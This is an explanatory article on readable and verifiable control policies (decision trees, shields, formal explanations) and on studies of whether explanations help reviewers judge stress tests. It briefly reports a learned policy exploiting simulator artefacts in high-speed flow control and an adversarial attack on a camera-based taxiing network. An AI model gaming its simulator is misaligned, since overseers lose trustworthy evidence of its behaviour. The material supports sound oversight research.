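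A small decision tree for the tank illustrates the difference. A decision tree reaches its output through a series of yes/no comparisons, and each possible end point is called a leaf. This one has four leaves:

| Gauge reading (bar) | Air supplied |
|---|---|
| 7.1 or more | 3.6 |
| 6.6 to 7.1 | 5.6 |
| 6.1 to 6.6 | 7.6 |
| Below 6.1 | 9.6 |

For readings between 5.6 and 7.6 bar, the tree never differs from the original formula by more than 1 unit. With a demand of 8 and a gauge that reads 0.2 bar too high, the formula passes the 20-minute test by 0.05 bar, but the tree fails it by 0.12 bar and first breaks the limit at minute 11. An auditor who used the tree to describe the original controller would be explaining a failure that the original did not have, though it would occur if the tree ran the compressor.

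In 2026, Montana, Jacobs and colleagues used a tree purely as a description in *Reinforcement Learning Control for Natural Circulation in a Marine Pressurised Water Reactor*. They trained a controller for a simplified submarine cooling loop that has lost its pump, so water circulates only because of temperature differences. The controller switches eight heaters, which stand in for the reactor's power, and must keep both legs of the loop below a temperature limit as the vessel tilts. Its seven inputs are the tilt angle and the current and two previous temperatures of each leg.

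The tree uses only the two current temperatures as inputs. With a depth of 11, it matched the policy's actions up to 97 per cent of the time, but Montana and colleagues call it "unusable to control the system" because of the missing inputs. Their claim that the tree enables verification of the policy seems too strong, because a proof about the tree wouldn't cover the cases where the policy acts differently, and those might lie near the temperature limit.

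The tree still helped the researchers find that the policy switches on all the heaters when the two legs have very different temperatures. They consider this mostly harmless because the physics of the loop prevents such differences. But a stuck temperature sensor could report a difference that doesn't exist, so an auditor would want a stress test with that fault.

Other recent methods also describe the controller without replacing it. *ORCAID* (2026) derives rules that imitate a policy with continuous actions and uses them to find ways to improve the policy. *eXplainable AI for data driven control* (2025) first approximates a controller with a simpler one, then applies inverse optimal control, which infers the objective a controller appears to optimize.

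### A heating controller distilled into a tree

*Go Beyond Black-box Policies* (An, Ding and Du, 2024) replaces the opaque controller. It starts with an existing method for heating and cooling buildings, in which a neural network predicts the room temperature and an optimizer tries random sequences of thermostat settings, so the result varies from run to run. In identical weather, the method had a more than 10 per cent chance of choosing 15 °C and a similar chance of choosing 22 °C.

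Their distillation has three steps:

1. Sample situations from the building's historical data and add a little noise. Covering even a coarse grid of all possible situations would have taken about 444 hours of computation.
2. Run the optimizer many times in each situation and record the setting it chooses most often.
3. Fit a decision tree to these pairs of situation and setting.

A program then checks each leaf by combining the comparisons on the path to it, which gives the exact range of inputs that leads there. If the range covers rooms that are too cold, the leaf's setting must be higher than the room temperature, and if it covers rooms that are too warm, the setting must be lower. The program corrects a faulty leaf by changing its setting to the middle of the comfort range. In the tree for Tucson, it corrected 88 leaves that would have failed to heat a room that was too cold. The tree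 for Pittsburgh needed no corrections.

This guarantees that the controller responds in the right direction, but not that the room becomes comfortable. The published pseudocode may also leave a gap because, taken literally, it checks only leaves whose entire range lies outside the comfort zone. If the zone begins at 20 °C, it would skip a leaf that covers room temperatures from 19 to 21 °C.

For rooms that are already comfortable, the researchers used the neural network to predict the next 15 minutes and estimated that the room would stay comfortable in about 95 per cent of cases. They argue that checking one step is equivalent to checking many, but the chance of staying comfortable all day can be much lower. If the steps were independent, only about one eight-hour day in five would stay comfortable throughout.

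The trees performed well in a simulated January:

| Monthly energy saving over the default controller | Pittsburgh | Tucson |
|---|---|---|
| CLUE, the best earlier method | 129.6 kWh | 32.5 kWh |
| Decision tree | 149.6 kWh | 71.8 kWh |

An and colleagues summarize this as 68.4 per cent more energy saved, roughly the average of 15 per cent in Pittsburgh and 121 per cent in Tucson. Adding the two cities together gives 37 per cent. They also report a 14.8 per cent improvement in comfort. These results count against the claim that readable controllers must perform worse, though the gain probably came from removing the randomness. The comparison doesn't include an opaque controller that also takes the most frequent setting, which might have done as well.

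A controller can be easy to verify without being easy to read. The Tucson tree has 3,291 nodes, and its longest path involves at least 11 comparisons. Rudin cites research suggesting that people can handle only about seven items at once. An engineer could follow one decision but could not keep the whole policy in mind. Size is less of an obstacle for a program, which found 88 errors that a human reader would probably have missed.

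The trees may also be larger than necessary. Their control performance stopped improving after about 100 training examples, and a tree fitted to 100 examples can have at most 100 leaves, compared with 1,646 in the Tucson tree. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) argue that extracted trees often remain too large for people to understand reliably, and they study pruning, which cuts branches from a finished tree. *BASIL* (2025) avoids extraction by evolving a compact set of rules in the simulator, using a score that accounts for complexity. It reports finding optimal policies for classical control tasks within seconds, but these tasks are much simpler than controlling most industrial plants.

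A formula is also sometimes easier to read than a tree. The tank's formula fits on one line, while a tree would need 40 leaves to match it to within 0.1 units between 5.6 and 7.6 bar.

### Shields with readable rules

A shield leaves the network in charge but blocks actions that are too risky. Its designer needs a model of the plant and a formal safety requirement. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the risk of taking action $a$ in state $s$ over the next $h$ steps as

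$$\text{risk}(s, a, h) = \sum_{s'} P(s, a, s') \cdot \text{risk}(s', h-1)$$

Here $P(s, a, s')$ is the probability that the action leads to state $s'$, and the last term is the probability of breaking the requirement from there even if the controller takes the safest action at every later step. The shield allows an action if its risk is no higher than a chosen threshold. A state is safe if the shield allows every action, critical if it allows only some, and dangerous if every action's risk exceeds the threshold, in which case the shield allows only the least risky action.

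For the tank, a shield that looks one minute ahead would enforce a simple rule:

$$u \ge d - 10\,(x - 6)$$

In the failed run, the shield would first intervene at minute 5, when the controller commands 7.67 units and the minimum is 7.68. It would then hold the pressure at the limit, and the run would just pass. But the rule requires the true pressure. If the shield used the same faulty gauge, it would calculate a minimum of only 4.7 units at minute 5. It would never intervene, and the run would fail as before.

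Shields are usually large lookup tables, which are almost as hard to understand as a network. Rieder and colleagues therefore break the explanation into three smaller trees. Suppose a car is at position 3 and an obstacle is at position 7. The first tree classifies the situation as critical, because the obstacle is between 3 and 10 metres away. The second shows that only braking is allowed, because the distance is less than 5 metres. The third shows that if the car kept its speed, it would reach position 5, where even braking could not prevent a collision.

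| Simulated task | Entries in the shield | Nodes in one complete tree | Nodes in the first tree | Nodes in the second tree (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane motorway, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three-lane motorway, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Aircraft taxiing, first version | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |

The first tree classifies every state exactly as the shield's risk calculation does, so Rudin's objection to imperfect imitations doesn't apply to it. However, the trees are small partly because they use quantities that a person chose in advance, such as the distance to the nearest car. The researchers measure clarity by the number of nodes and leave a user study to later work. The trees also explain only why the shield blocks an action, not why the network chooses one permitted action over another.

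Controllers that rely on camera images are harder to make readable or prove safe. In the taxiing task, the shield receives the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line as numbers. The taxiing network that Julian and colleagues attacked received only a camera image. If a second network estimated the shield's inputs from the same image, a slightly altered image might mislead both. Rudin maintains that some forms of interpretability can be built into vision models without losing accuracy, but she concedes that interpretability is much harder to define for images. Trees and formulas can make the decision readable once the aircraft's position is known, but the position must still be estimated from the image.

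### Proving which inputs were enough

A formal explanation keeps the network and proves something about a particular action. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023), in *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*, look for a set of inputs $E$ that is sufficient for the action. If these inputs keep their recorded values $v_i$, the network $N$ chooses the same action $c$ whatever the other inputs are:

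$$\forall x: \Bigl(\bigwedge_{i \in E} x_i = v_i\Bigr) \rightarrow N(x) = c$$

Such a set can reveal a dependence that a sensitivity map misses. Suppose a controller switches a compressor on when the higher of two gauge readings is below 6.5 bar, and the gauges show 6.3 and 6.2 bar. Neither reading alone guarantees the action, because the other gauge could read 7 bar, so the formal explanation includes both.

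To find such a set, a program starts with all the inputs fixed. It frees one input and uses a solver, a program for logical and arithmetic problems, to check whether any value of that input could change the action. If none could, the input stays free. Otherwise, the program fixes it again. Once it has tried every input, none of those still fixed can be freed without possibly changing the action. A different set might be smaller, but finding the smallest one takes more work.

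For a run of several steps, the program also needs the rules for how one state leads to the next. Bassan and colleagues demonstrate this with GridWorld, a simple game in which an agent crosses a grid to reach a target while avoiding obstacles. The agent receives 8 inputs at each step, so a run of 8 steps has 64. Fixing five of them, some of the location inputs at the first step and one sensor reading at the sixth, was enough to guarantee all eight moves. The other 59 could have taken any values the game's rules allow.

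This is a stronger result than a heuristic map can offer, and the researchers found that popular heuristic methods often produced insufficient sets. But the proof covers only readings that the rules of the game allow, and a broken sensor can produce readings that they forbid. An auditor could instead explain each step separately, without assuming anything about how the steps are connected, but the explanations would be much larger. In GridWorld, they averaged about 35 inputs per run, compared with 7 for the smallest sets found with the rules.

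The computation is also demanding. The best method for finding the smallest sets took 39 seconds on average and finished in 99.7 per cent of the GridWorld cases. A method that treated all the steps as one large problem finished in 29.8 per cent, despite a time limit of three hours per step. The longest runs had 14 steps and 112 inputs in total, while a stress test with ten inputs at each of 1,000 steps would have 10,000. Even when a sufficient set is found, it does not show how the network used the inputs or why the run failed.

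*Fanoos* (Bayani and Mitsch, 2020) uses similar techniques to answer questions about a whole controller. A user can ask when the controller behaves in a certain way, and the program divides the possible inputs into boxes and calculates bounds on the outputs for each. In its formal mode, the answer may include a few irrelevant situations but never omits a relevant one. An auditor could ask when a compressor controller supplies less than 5 units even though the pressure is below 6.5 bar. The answer would give her scenarios worth testing.

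### High-speed flow and the price of a simple rule

*Glass-Box Deep Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Flow Control* (Jagtap, 2026) extends the case for readable controllers to aircraft and engines that operate near or above the speed of sound. Controllers there may have to prevent flutter (a vibration that can damage a wing) or unstart (a breakdown of the airflow into an engine). Simulators of high-speed flow often blur shock waves, and a policy may learn to exploit the blur instead of controlling the shock. An engineer who can read the policy is more likely to notice this.

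Jagtap suggests several ways to make policies readable. Developers could limit the network's size and number of inputs, use physical quantities such as the position of the shock, or distil the policy into a short formula. They could also combine a classical controller with a small learned correction.

The last idea would preserve the proof for the tank. Suppose a network may adjust the formula's air supply by at most 1 unit in either direction. In the worst case it removes 1 unit every minute, which uses up 0.25 bar of the margin. The guarantee then holds whenever $b + (d-5)/4$ is at most 0.75, whatever the network computes. The network could still save energy within its limits, and nobody would have to understand the network to trust the guarantee.

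Jagtap concedes that making a controller readable can reduce its performance, because a simple rule may be unable to express the strategies that make learned controllers attractive, such as exploiting subtle instabilities in the flow. He expects a range of compromises between performance and simplicity, and asks researchers to report both. His position is more cautious than Rudin's, but he offers no experiment to support it. The heating study shows that a readable controller can match an opaque one on a slow system with six inputs, but it provides little evidence about controlling a shock wave that moves within milliseconds.

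### The tests and artefacts that remain

A proof about a controller in a feedback loop holds only for the model of the plant. Suppose the model assumes a tank without a leak, the tank's gauge reads 0.2 bar too high, and the demand is 8. The sum in the proof is 0.95, so the pressure should never fall below 6 bar. If the real tank leaks 0.4 units a minute, the pressure settles at 5.95 bar, even though the proof contains no error.

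Stress tests can therefore concentrate on the assumptions. For the tank, these would include leaks, delays in the compressor and gauge errors larger than the proof allows. A falsification tool can search for the smallest departure from the model that causes a failure. What else an auditor needs depends on the kind of controller:

| Controller | Explanation artefact | Tests that matter most |
|---|---|---|
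| Decision tree in place of the network | The comparisons that led to the action at important moments | Readings near the thresholds, and the effect of any edited leaves |
| Network behind a shield | A log of blocked actions and the reason for each | Faulty inputs to the shield, and dangerous states |
| Network with formal explanations | The proved set of inputs for important actions | The full set of stress tests, because nothing limits the network |
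| Formula with a bounded correction | The formula, and a plot of the correction over time | The correction held at its worst value |

A readable rule makes the sensitivity map largely unnecessary, because the reader can see which inputs matter. The reader still needs the annotated plot to see when the pressure crossed the limit. The comparison with a reference controller also remains useful, because the rule doesn't show whether another controller would have passed the same test.

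The audit record should list a proof like any other result, along with the exact property proved, the plant model, the permitted range of each input, and the program that checked the proof. It should also include evidence that the model fits the real machine. For the tank, an engineer could raise the air supply by 1 unit while demand is constant and check that the pressure rises 0.1 bar a minute faster than before.

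## Whether explanations help reviewers judge a test result

Even when a controller comes with a proof, someone has to judge its test results. People who want an explanation with every verdict assume that explanations improve this judgement, and researchers can test that assumption on reviewers.

### What counts as help

An explanation of a failed test helps if it leads more reviewers to the true cause, which may lie outside the controller. *Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging* (2026) points out that engineers have to separate real faults in a system from faults in the test, such as a scenario outside the conditions the system was built for. When the compressed-air tank fails at a demand of 13, the main cause is a compressor that cannot keep up, so an auditor would be wrong to blame only the network.

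An explanation of a passed test helps if it leads more reviewers to reject passes obtained for a wrong reason, such as in the tank test that stops after five minutes. Reviewers must also keep accepting sound passes, since they could catch every bad one by rejecting everything. An explanation does harm if it leads reviewers to a wrong verdict they would have avoided without it.

Many studies instead ask people how satisfied they are with an explanation, or how much they trust the system. A fluent caption that attributes a failure to the wrong part can raise these ratings as easily as a correct one. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* points out that such ratings assume people understand if enough of them feel that they do. In *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024), people seemed able to pick out misleading replies from a language model when they compared replies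 side by side, but their ratings of single replies did not show the difference.

*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends measures with right and wrong answers, such as whether a user can predict the agent's next action or sub-goal. These measures are better than ratings, but they still don't test everything an audit requires. For example, a reviewer could correctly predict that the tank's compressor will supply 8 units without realizing that the gauge is wrong.

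### Repair as a measure of explanation

*Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, from August 2026, proposes judging explanation methods by a stricter measure, whether they help someone repair a broken agent. The paper describes a planned benchmark, EvalXRL, and has no results yet.

A language model that writes code plays the developer. It receives a trained agent with a planted fault, the source code and one explanation method, which it can use as often as its budget allows. It then submits a repaired agent, which a separate program scores:

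$$\text{score} = \frac{P_{\text{post}} - P_{\text{broken}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{broken}}}$$

Here $P$ is the agent's performance, measured after the repair, with the fault, and without any fault. If the agent earns 40 points with the fault, 100 without it and 85 after the repair, the score is 0.75, because the repair recovers 45 of the 60 lost points. One of the planted faults, a temperature sensor that reads 5 °C too high in a simulated data centre, resembles the tank's fault.

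As a control, the benchmark scores the language model without any explanation method and subtracts that score from the score it gets with each method. In another control, the model gets a plain description of the fault, which shows how much of the difficulty is in repairing the fault rather than diagnosing it. The researchers predict that at least one method will do worse than no method on at least one fault, because an explanation can report a real symptom that isn't the cause. A sensitivity map of the tank could easily do this, because it has a row for the gauge but none for demand.

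The benchmark can't show whether explanations help anyone reject an undeserved pass, because every agent in it is broken and the language model is given this information from the start. The researchers also concede that a method might raise the score without improving understanding. Because a language model processes structured text differently from how a person reads a plot, they propose interviewing about 12 people who know software to check whether the model's results match human judgement.

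People have done related tasks with some success. The paper recounts a 2021 experiment in which Olson and colleagues kept a Space Invaders agent from seeing the position of its own ship. The share of non-experts who identified this flaw rose from 57 to 90 per cent after they saw altered game states that would have changed the agent's action.

### Language models as auditors

Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, tested what an auditor does with evidence about a model's internals. The auditor was a small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, which wrote reports on 60 passages of AI policy and regulation. Each report had to identify the issues in a passage and cite evidence. For each passage, Yoo kept the instructions the same and varied the evidence across ten conditions, producing 600 reports. Some conditions supplied notes on the passage, and others supplied internal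 readings from a second language model that had processed it.

Human reviewers wrote reference answers before they saw any report, and then scored 240 of the reports from 1 to 5. A high score is good except in the last column:

| Evidence supplied | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on the passage | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
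| Internal readings | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |

With internal readings, the auditor cited about ten pieces of evidence per report instead of four, but it tied its claims to the passage less well in 53 of the 60 cases. The combination scored highest on usefulness, but it also contained about 23 pieces of evidence, compared with about three in the notes alone, so its advantage may come from quantity.

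In a shuffled control, Yoo gave the auditor internal readings that belonged to a different passage. The auditor cited almost as many readings as before. In 39 of the 60 cases, the report was largely correct about the passage but still misused evidence badly, and only three of those 39 reports warned that the evidence was weak. Similarly, an auditor of a stress test could reach the right verdict from the trace and then support it with a sensitivity map from another run. Her verdict would still be correct, but the map would mislead anyone who later used it to repair the controller.

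Organizing evidence can also make it easier to find. Mao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Before Profitable*, asked a language model to find specific evidence in 44 records of how AI agents had developed trading strategies. The model returned the exact location and matching hash for 100 per cent of the requested evidence when the files were organized by stage and linked to one another, 43.2 per cent when the same files were unorganized, and 27.6 per cent when it had only the final files. It was allowed the same number of lookups each time.

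This result is a good reason to organize an audit record well, but the test measured only whether an auditor can find evidence. The model didn't have to decide whether a strategy was sound. Some of the requested evidence may also not have been in the final files at all.

### People looking for faults in agents

The game-playing agent that Lam and colleagues studied won 80 to 90 per cent of its games against other agents. But when its developers checked one lost game, they found that the agent expected the enemy's damaged base to regain health in 26,540 of 103,520 predicted moves, which the rules forbid.

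Lam and colleagues then recruited seven graduate students who had taken a course in reinforcement learning. After a half-hour tutorial, the students spent the rest of a two-hour session writing rules to check the agent's predictions. They wrote 126, of which 98 followed from the rules of the game and 12 described situations that were only worth inspecting. The other 16 were wrong, so about one rule in eight would have reported a fault where there was none. The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether the students would have found fewer faults by watching replays.

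In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) compared people who received explanations with people who did not. They showed 70 people recruited online four videos of an agent failing to make coffee in a simple game world. In each video, the researchers had altered the world, for example by moving or removing an object. Participants had to identify the altered object and what had happened to it, choosing from 16 possible answers. Everyone saw the video and four snapshots from it. For 37 people, chosen at random, each snapshot came with a generated picture of the world the agent would have needed to see to act correctly.

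With the pictures, 64.9 per cent of the answers were correct, compared with 26.5 per cent without them. The time per video was about the same, at just over three and a half minutes. In the hardest case, where the missing object wasn't needed for the recipe, 27 per cent of the answers were correct with the pictures and 3 per cent without them.

This is the clearest evidence so far that an explanation can help people find the cause of a failure. But the researchers had trained the agents only in the unaltered world, so the generated pictures probably looked much like that world, and a participant could find the change by comparing two images. An engineer who can compare a failed run with a passing one has a similar advantage. All the agents in the study failed, and none of the pictures was deliberately misleading. Trust and satisfaction rose along with accuracy, so the study doesn't show what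 those ratings would have been if the pictures had been wrong.

Being able to check a suspicion may matter as much as the explanation itself. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) compared a fixed set of highlight videos with ASQ-IT, a tool that lets users request clips of an agent in situations they specify. Six of the eight ASQ-IT users revised their first idea about the agent's fault after requesting clips to test it. According to *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, the people with highlight videos started with better ideas, and the ASQ-IT users did better only once they could check theirs. The ASQ-IT group was small, so this is only a hint, but it suggests giving auditors a way to rerun a test as well as a plot of it.

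Reviewers must also understand the pass rule. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people whether a rule in signal temporal logic guaranteed that a robot team would win a game of capture the flag, permitted a loss, or could not be satisfied by any plan. People were right 45 per cent of the time and tended to approve rules, including ones that permitted a loss. Translating the rule into indented English or a decision tree made no significant difference. People who knew formal methods did better but were often overconfident.

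A follow-up, *STL* (Hurley et al., 2024), found 65 per cent accuracy and no significant benefit from active learning or feedback. The task is harder than reading "pressure at least 6.0 bar for 20 minutes". Still, these results are evidence against assuming that a formula or tree is readable because a person could in principle work through it. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers that claimed such readability for formal rules, and none had tested it on anyone but its own authors.

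### The case that explanations raise unwarranted confidence

A reader who can't check an explanation's reasons for a conclusion may take their existence as a sign that the conclusion is right. An auditor who reads a plausible caption under a pass could therefore stop looking before she notices that the pressure is still falling.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this with school-leavers who judged a language model's answers to difficult science and mathematics problems. There were five groups of 25 people. Each person saw four correct and four incorrect answers and earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

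| Shown with the answer | Answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.3% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| An argument for the answer | 66.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 57.3% | 40.9% | 60.4% |
| The model's full reasoning | 64.5% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 58.5% | 43.6% | 56.2% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right. People did accept more answers when they saw an argument for them. But of the answers people accepted, the share that were wrong was highest among those who saw no explanation, which doesn't fit the conclusion well.

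An auditor would care more about how many of the wrong answers people accepted. The published accuracy figures imply that people accepted about 53 per cent of them with no explanation, 58 per cent with a one-sided argument, and 47 per cent with both sides. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so chance could easily account for these differences. The study also gives another reason to be cautious about ratings, because the full reasoning tied for the most correct judgements, but people rated it and its summary least helpful for understanding how the model reached its answer.

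Other experiments give the worry limited support. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode wrong AI advice 40.0 per cent of the time without an explanation and 37.7 per cent with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), eye tracking showed that people given an explanation looked at it more and at the shift plan less. The explanation didn't significantly change how often they accepted the advice or how confident they felt. But the researchers suspect that people read it instead of checking the plan, the same mistake an auditor would make by reading a caption instead of the curve.

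Overall accuracy can hide a change in the kinds of mistakes people make. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) tested two designs with 290 people, one that gave a recommendation and one that helped users examine hypotheses. Performance was the same, but people given recommendations demanded less evidence before deciding, so they made a different mix of errors. Experts were as susceptible to this effect as novices.

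Benk and Miller used signal detection theory, which separates a reviewer's ability to tell cases apart from her threshold for deciding. If $H$ is the share of bad passes that she rejects and $F$ the share of sound passes that she rejects, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(z(H) + z(F)\bigr)$$

where $z$ converts a share into standard deviations of the normal distribution. A high $d'$ means that she can tell good from bad, and a high $c$ that she is inclined to accept. Suppose one reviewer rejects 84 per cent of bad passes and 16 per cent of sound ones, while another rejects 69 and 7 per cent. Both have a $d'$ of about 2, and their overall accuracy is 84 and 81 per cent. But the second lets through almost twice as many bad passes. A design that shows the word "pass" before the evidence could have this effect, and a study that reported only accuracy might miss it.

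### The reply that plots and comparisons are different

Defenders of explanation artefacts can answer that a plot is a neutral display of evidence. If a program draws it by rules that nobody can change after the test, the developer can't adjust it to suit the result, and it contains evidence against a verdict as well as for it. A comparison with a reference controller goes further by showing the reader an alternative.

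The best evidence that explanations help reviewers comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). Factory workers at Siemens each inspected 200 images of electronic products with the help of an AI quality score. Some saw only the score, and others also saw a heatmap of suspected defects. A second experiment made the same comparison with 113 radiologists looking for lung lesions on X-rays.

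| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Followed correct AI predictions | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Overruled wrong AI predictions | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The heatmaps raised accuracy in both groups without slowing anyone down. With them, the factory workers caught more of the AI's mistakes, but the radiologists caught somewhat fewer. This may be because the workers could compare the marked spot with a picture of a faultless product, which they all had, whereas a faint shadow on an X-ray is harder to judge by looking again.

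If that is right, an annotated plot should be closer to the factory case, because a reader can check its marks against the trace. A sensitivity map is closer to the radiologists' case, or worse, because nobody can confirm it by eye.

Explanations can mislead people even when they are visual. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people chose an answer, saw an AI suggestion with an explanation, and could then switch. When the AI was wrong, text explanations were the most misleading for people without AI experience, 73.3 per cent of whom switched. For people with AI experience, bar charts were the most misleading, and 59.0 per cent switched. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites earlier research in which misleading visual cues were often more persuasive than errors in text. The engineers who read stress tests may have more in common with the participants who had AI experience.

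### How far the results carry over to control engineers

None of these experiments asked control engineers to judge a stress test. The closest ones, the game studies, used invented worlds and mostly lay participants, and the faults they included were visible in a picture. A control engineer knows how pressure and flow should behave, so she may need less help than someone new to a fictional coffee recipe. But she may also face faults that a single snapshot can't show, such as a slow oscillation.

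Results from language models are even weaker evidence. Yoo's auditor could often get the answer by reading the policy passage, without the extra evidence, and Mao and colleagues tested only retrieval. Both results are reasonable warnings for anyone who plans to have a language model review audit records, but we can infer little from them about how a person reads a time-series plot.

In most studies of over-reliance, the AI gives an answer that may be wrong. A stress-test verdict follows mechanically from the trace, so it is usually correct about the test that was run. But an auditor can misinterpret it, for instance by treating a short test as evidence about a long one. Explanations could affect that kind of error differently from errors in judging a language model's answer to an exam question.

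Professionals may be harder to mislead. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies of explanations that found automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it, and four that did not. Those four all used experts on tasks from their own field. The evidence of bias came largely from paid online workers with little stake in the task, and it was much weaker for experts doing familiar work.

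Expertise isn't a reliable safeguard, though, so it would be unwise to assume that a qualified assessor is immune. In *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang et al., 2024), professional pilots who received only a recommendation thought beyond the system's limits significantly less often than pilots with a baseline version. The results for the radiologists with heatmaps and for Benk and Miller's experts support the same conclusion.

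### An experiment that could settle the matter

A decisive experiment needs cases with a known right answer. The experimenter can start from a run that passes under documented normal conditions and change one thing, so that the planted change is the cause by construction. The tank is too simple for a real study, because an engineer could solve it by hand, but it shows the kinds of case required:

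| Verdict | What the experimenter plants | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fail | Gauge reads 0.3 bar too high | The gauge |
| Fail | Controller responds half as strongly | The controller |
| Fail | Demand of 13 | The scenario, which no controller could pass |
| Pass | Test with the faulty gauge stops after five minutes | Reject |
| Pass | Pass rule uses the faulty gauge's reading | Reject |
| Pass | Nothing | Accept |

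The experiment would randomly assign control engineers to four groups. One group would receive the verdict and margin without an explanation. The other three would also receive an explanation, which would be an annotated plot for one group, a sensitivity map for another and a comparison with a reference controller for the third. Everyone should have the trace and be able to rerun the test, because people who defend reporting only the verdict rely on reviewers having that access.

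Each engineer could judge 24 cases in random order: eight fails, eight sound passes and eight passes for a wrong reason. In the three groups with artefacts, two cases of each kind would come with a misleading artefact. This could be a map or plot from a different run, an idea taken from Yoo's shuffled control, or a comparison with a reference too weak to pass. Misleading artefacts have to be fairly rare, or reviewers will learn to ignore all artefacts. The engineers should be told beforehand that some material may be wrong, and afterwards which items were.

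The experiment would mainly measure how often reviewers identify the correct cause of a fail, how often they reject bad passes and sound passes, and how many minutes they spend on each case. Reviewers should also state their confidence, so that the experimenter can see whether it rises when accuracy does not. The experiment could omit satisfaction ratings without much loss.

The number of engineers depends on the size of effect that would matter. Suppose reviewers reject half of the bad passes without an artefact ($p_1 = 0.5$), and an increase to 65 per cent ($p_2 = 0.65$) would justify the effort of making one. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting this at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs

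$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\bigl(p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr)}{(p_2 - p_1)^2} \approx 166$$

independent judgements. Judgements by the same person resemble one another. With a correlation of 0.1 between them and six bad passes with accurate artefacts per person, the figure rises to about 250. That means 42 engineers in each group and 168 in all. At ten minutes a case, each would give up four hours. For the misleading artefacts, a study of this size could detect only a fairly large effect, of a little over 20 percentage points.

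Recruiting so many engineers is difficult but not unrealistic. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) placed 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant. It split them into four groups of 23, each with a different kind of support, and one group's support included an AI system. With groups of that size, the design above could detect a difference of about 20 points.

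The three views predict different results. If reviewers with an artefact reject more bad passes and find more causes, and misleading artefacts do little harm, the case for explaining every verdict is much stronger. If artefacts raise confidence but not accuracy, or if misleading ones harm reviewers' judgement more than accurate ones help it, the reproducible verdict is the safer basis for an audit. The answer could well differ between the plot and the map. A fifth group, given a readable controller instead of a network, would test the remaining view, though Siu and colleagues' results suggest that this group might not succeed.

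Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, discuss similar experiments for people who supervise AI systems in use. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that these supervisors can remain aware of automation bias. An assessor could use a checklist to confirm that supervisors were warned about it, or could plant errors and count how many they catch. Langer and colleagues note that a checklist takes little effort but may certify oversight that doesn't work, while experiments need expertise in human behaviour and may not carry over to other settings. A study of stress-test reviewers should therefore cover at least two quite different machines, such as a compressor and a vehicle, before anyone generalises its result.
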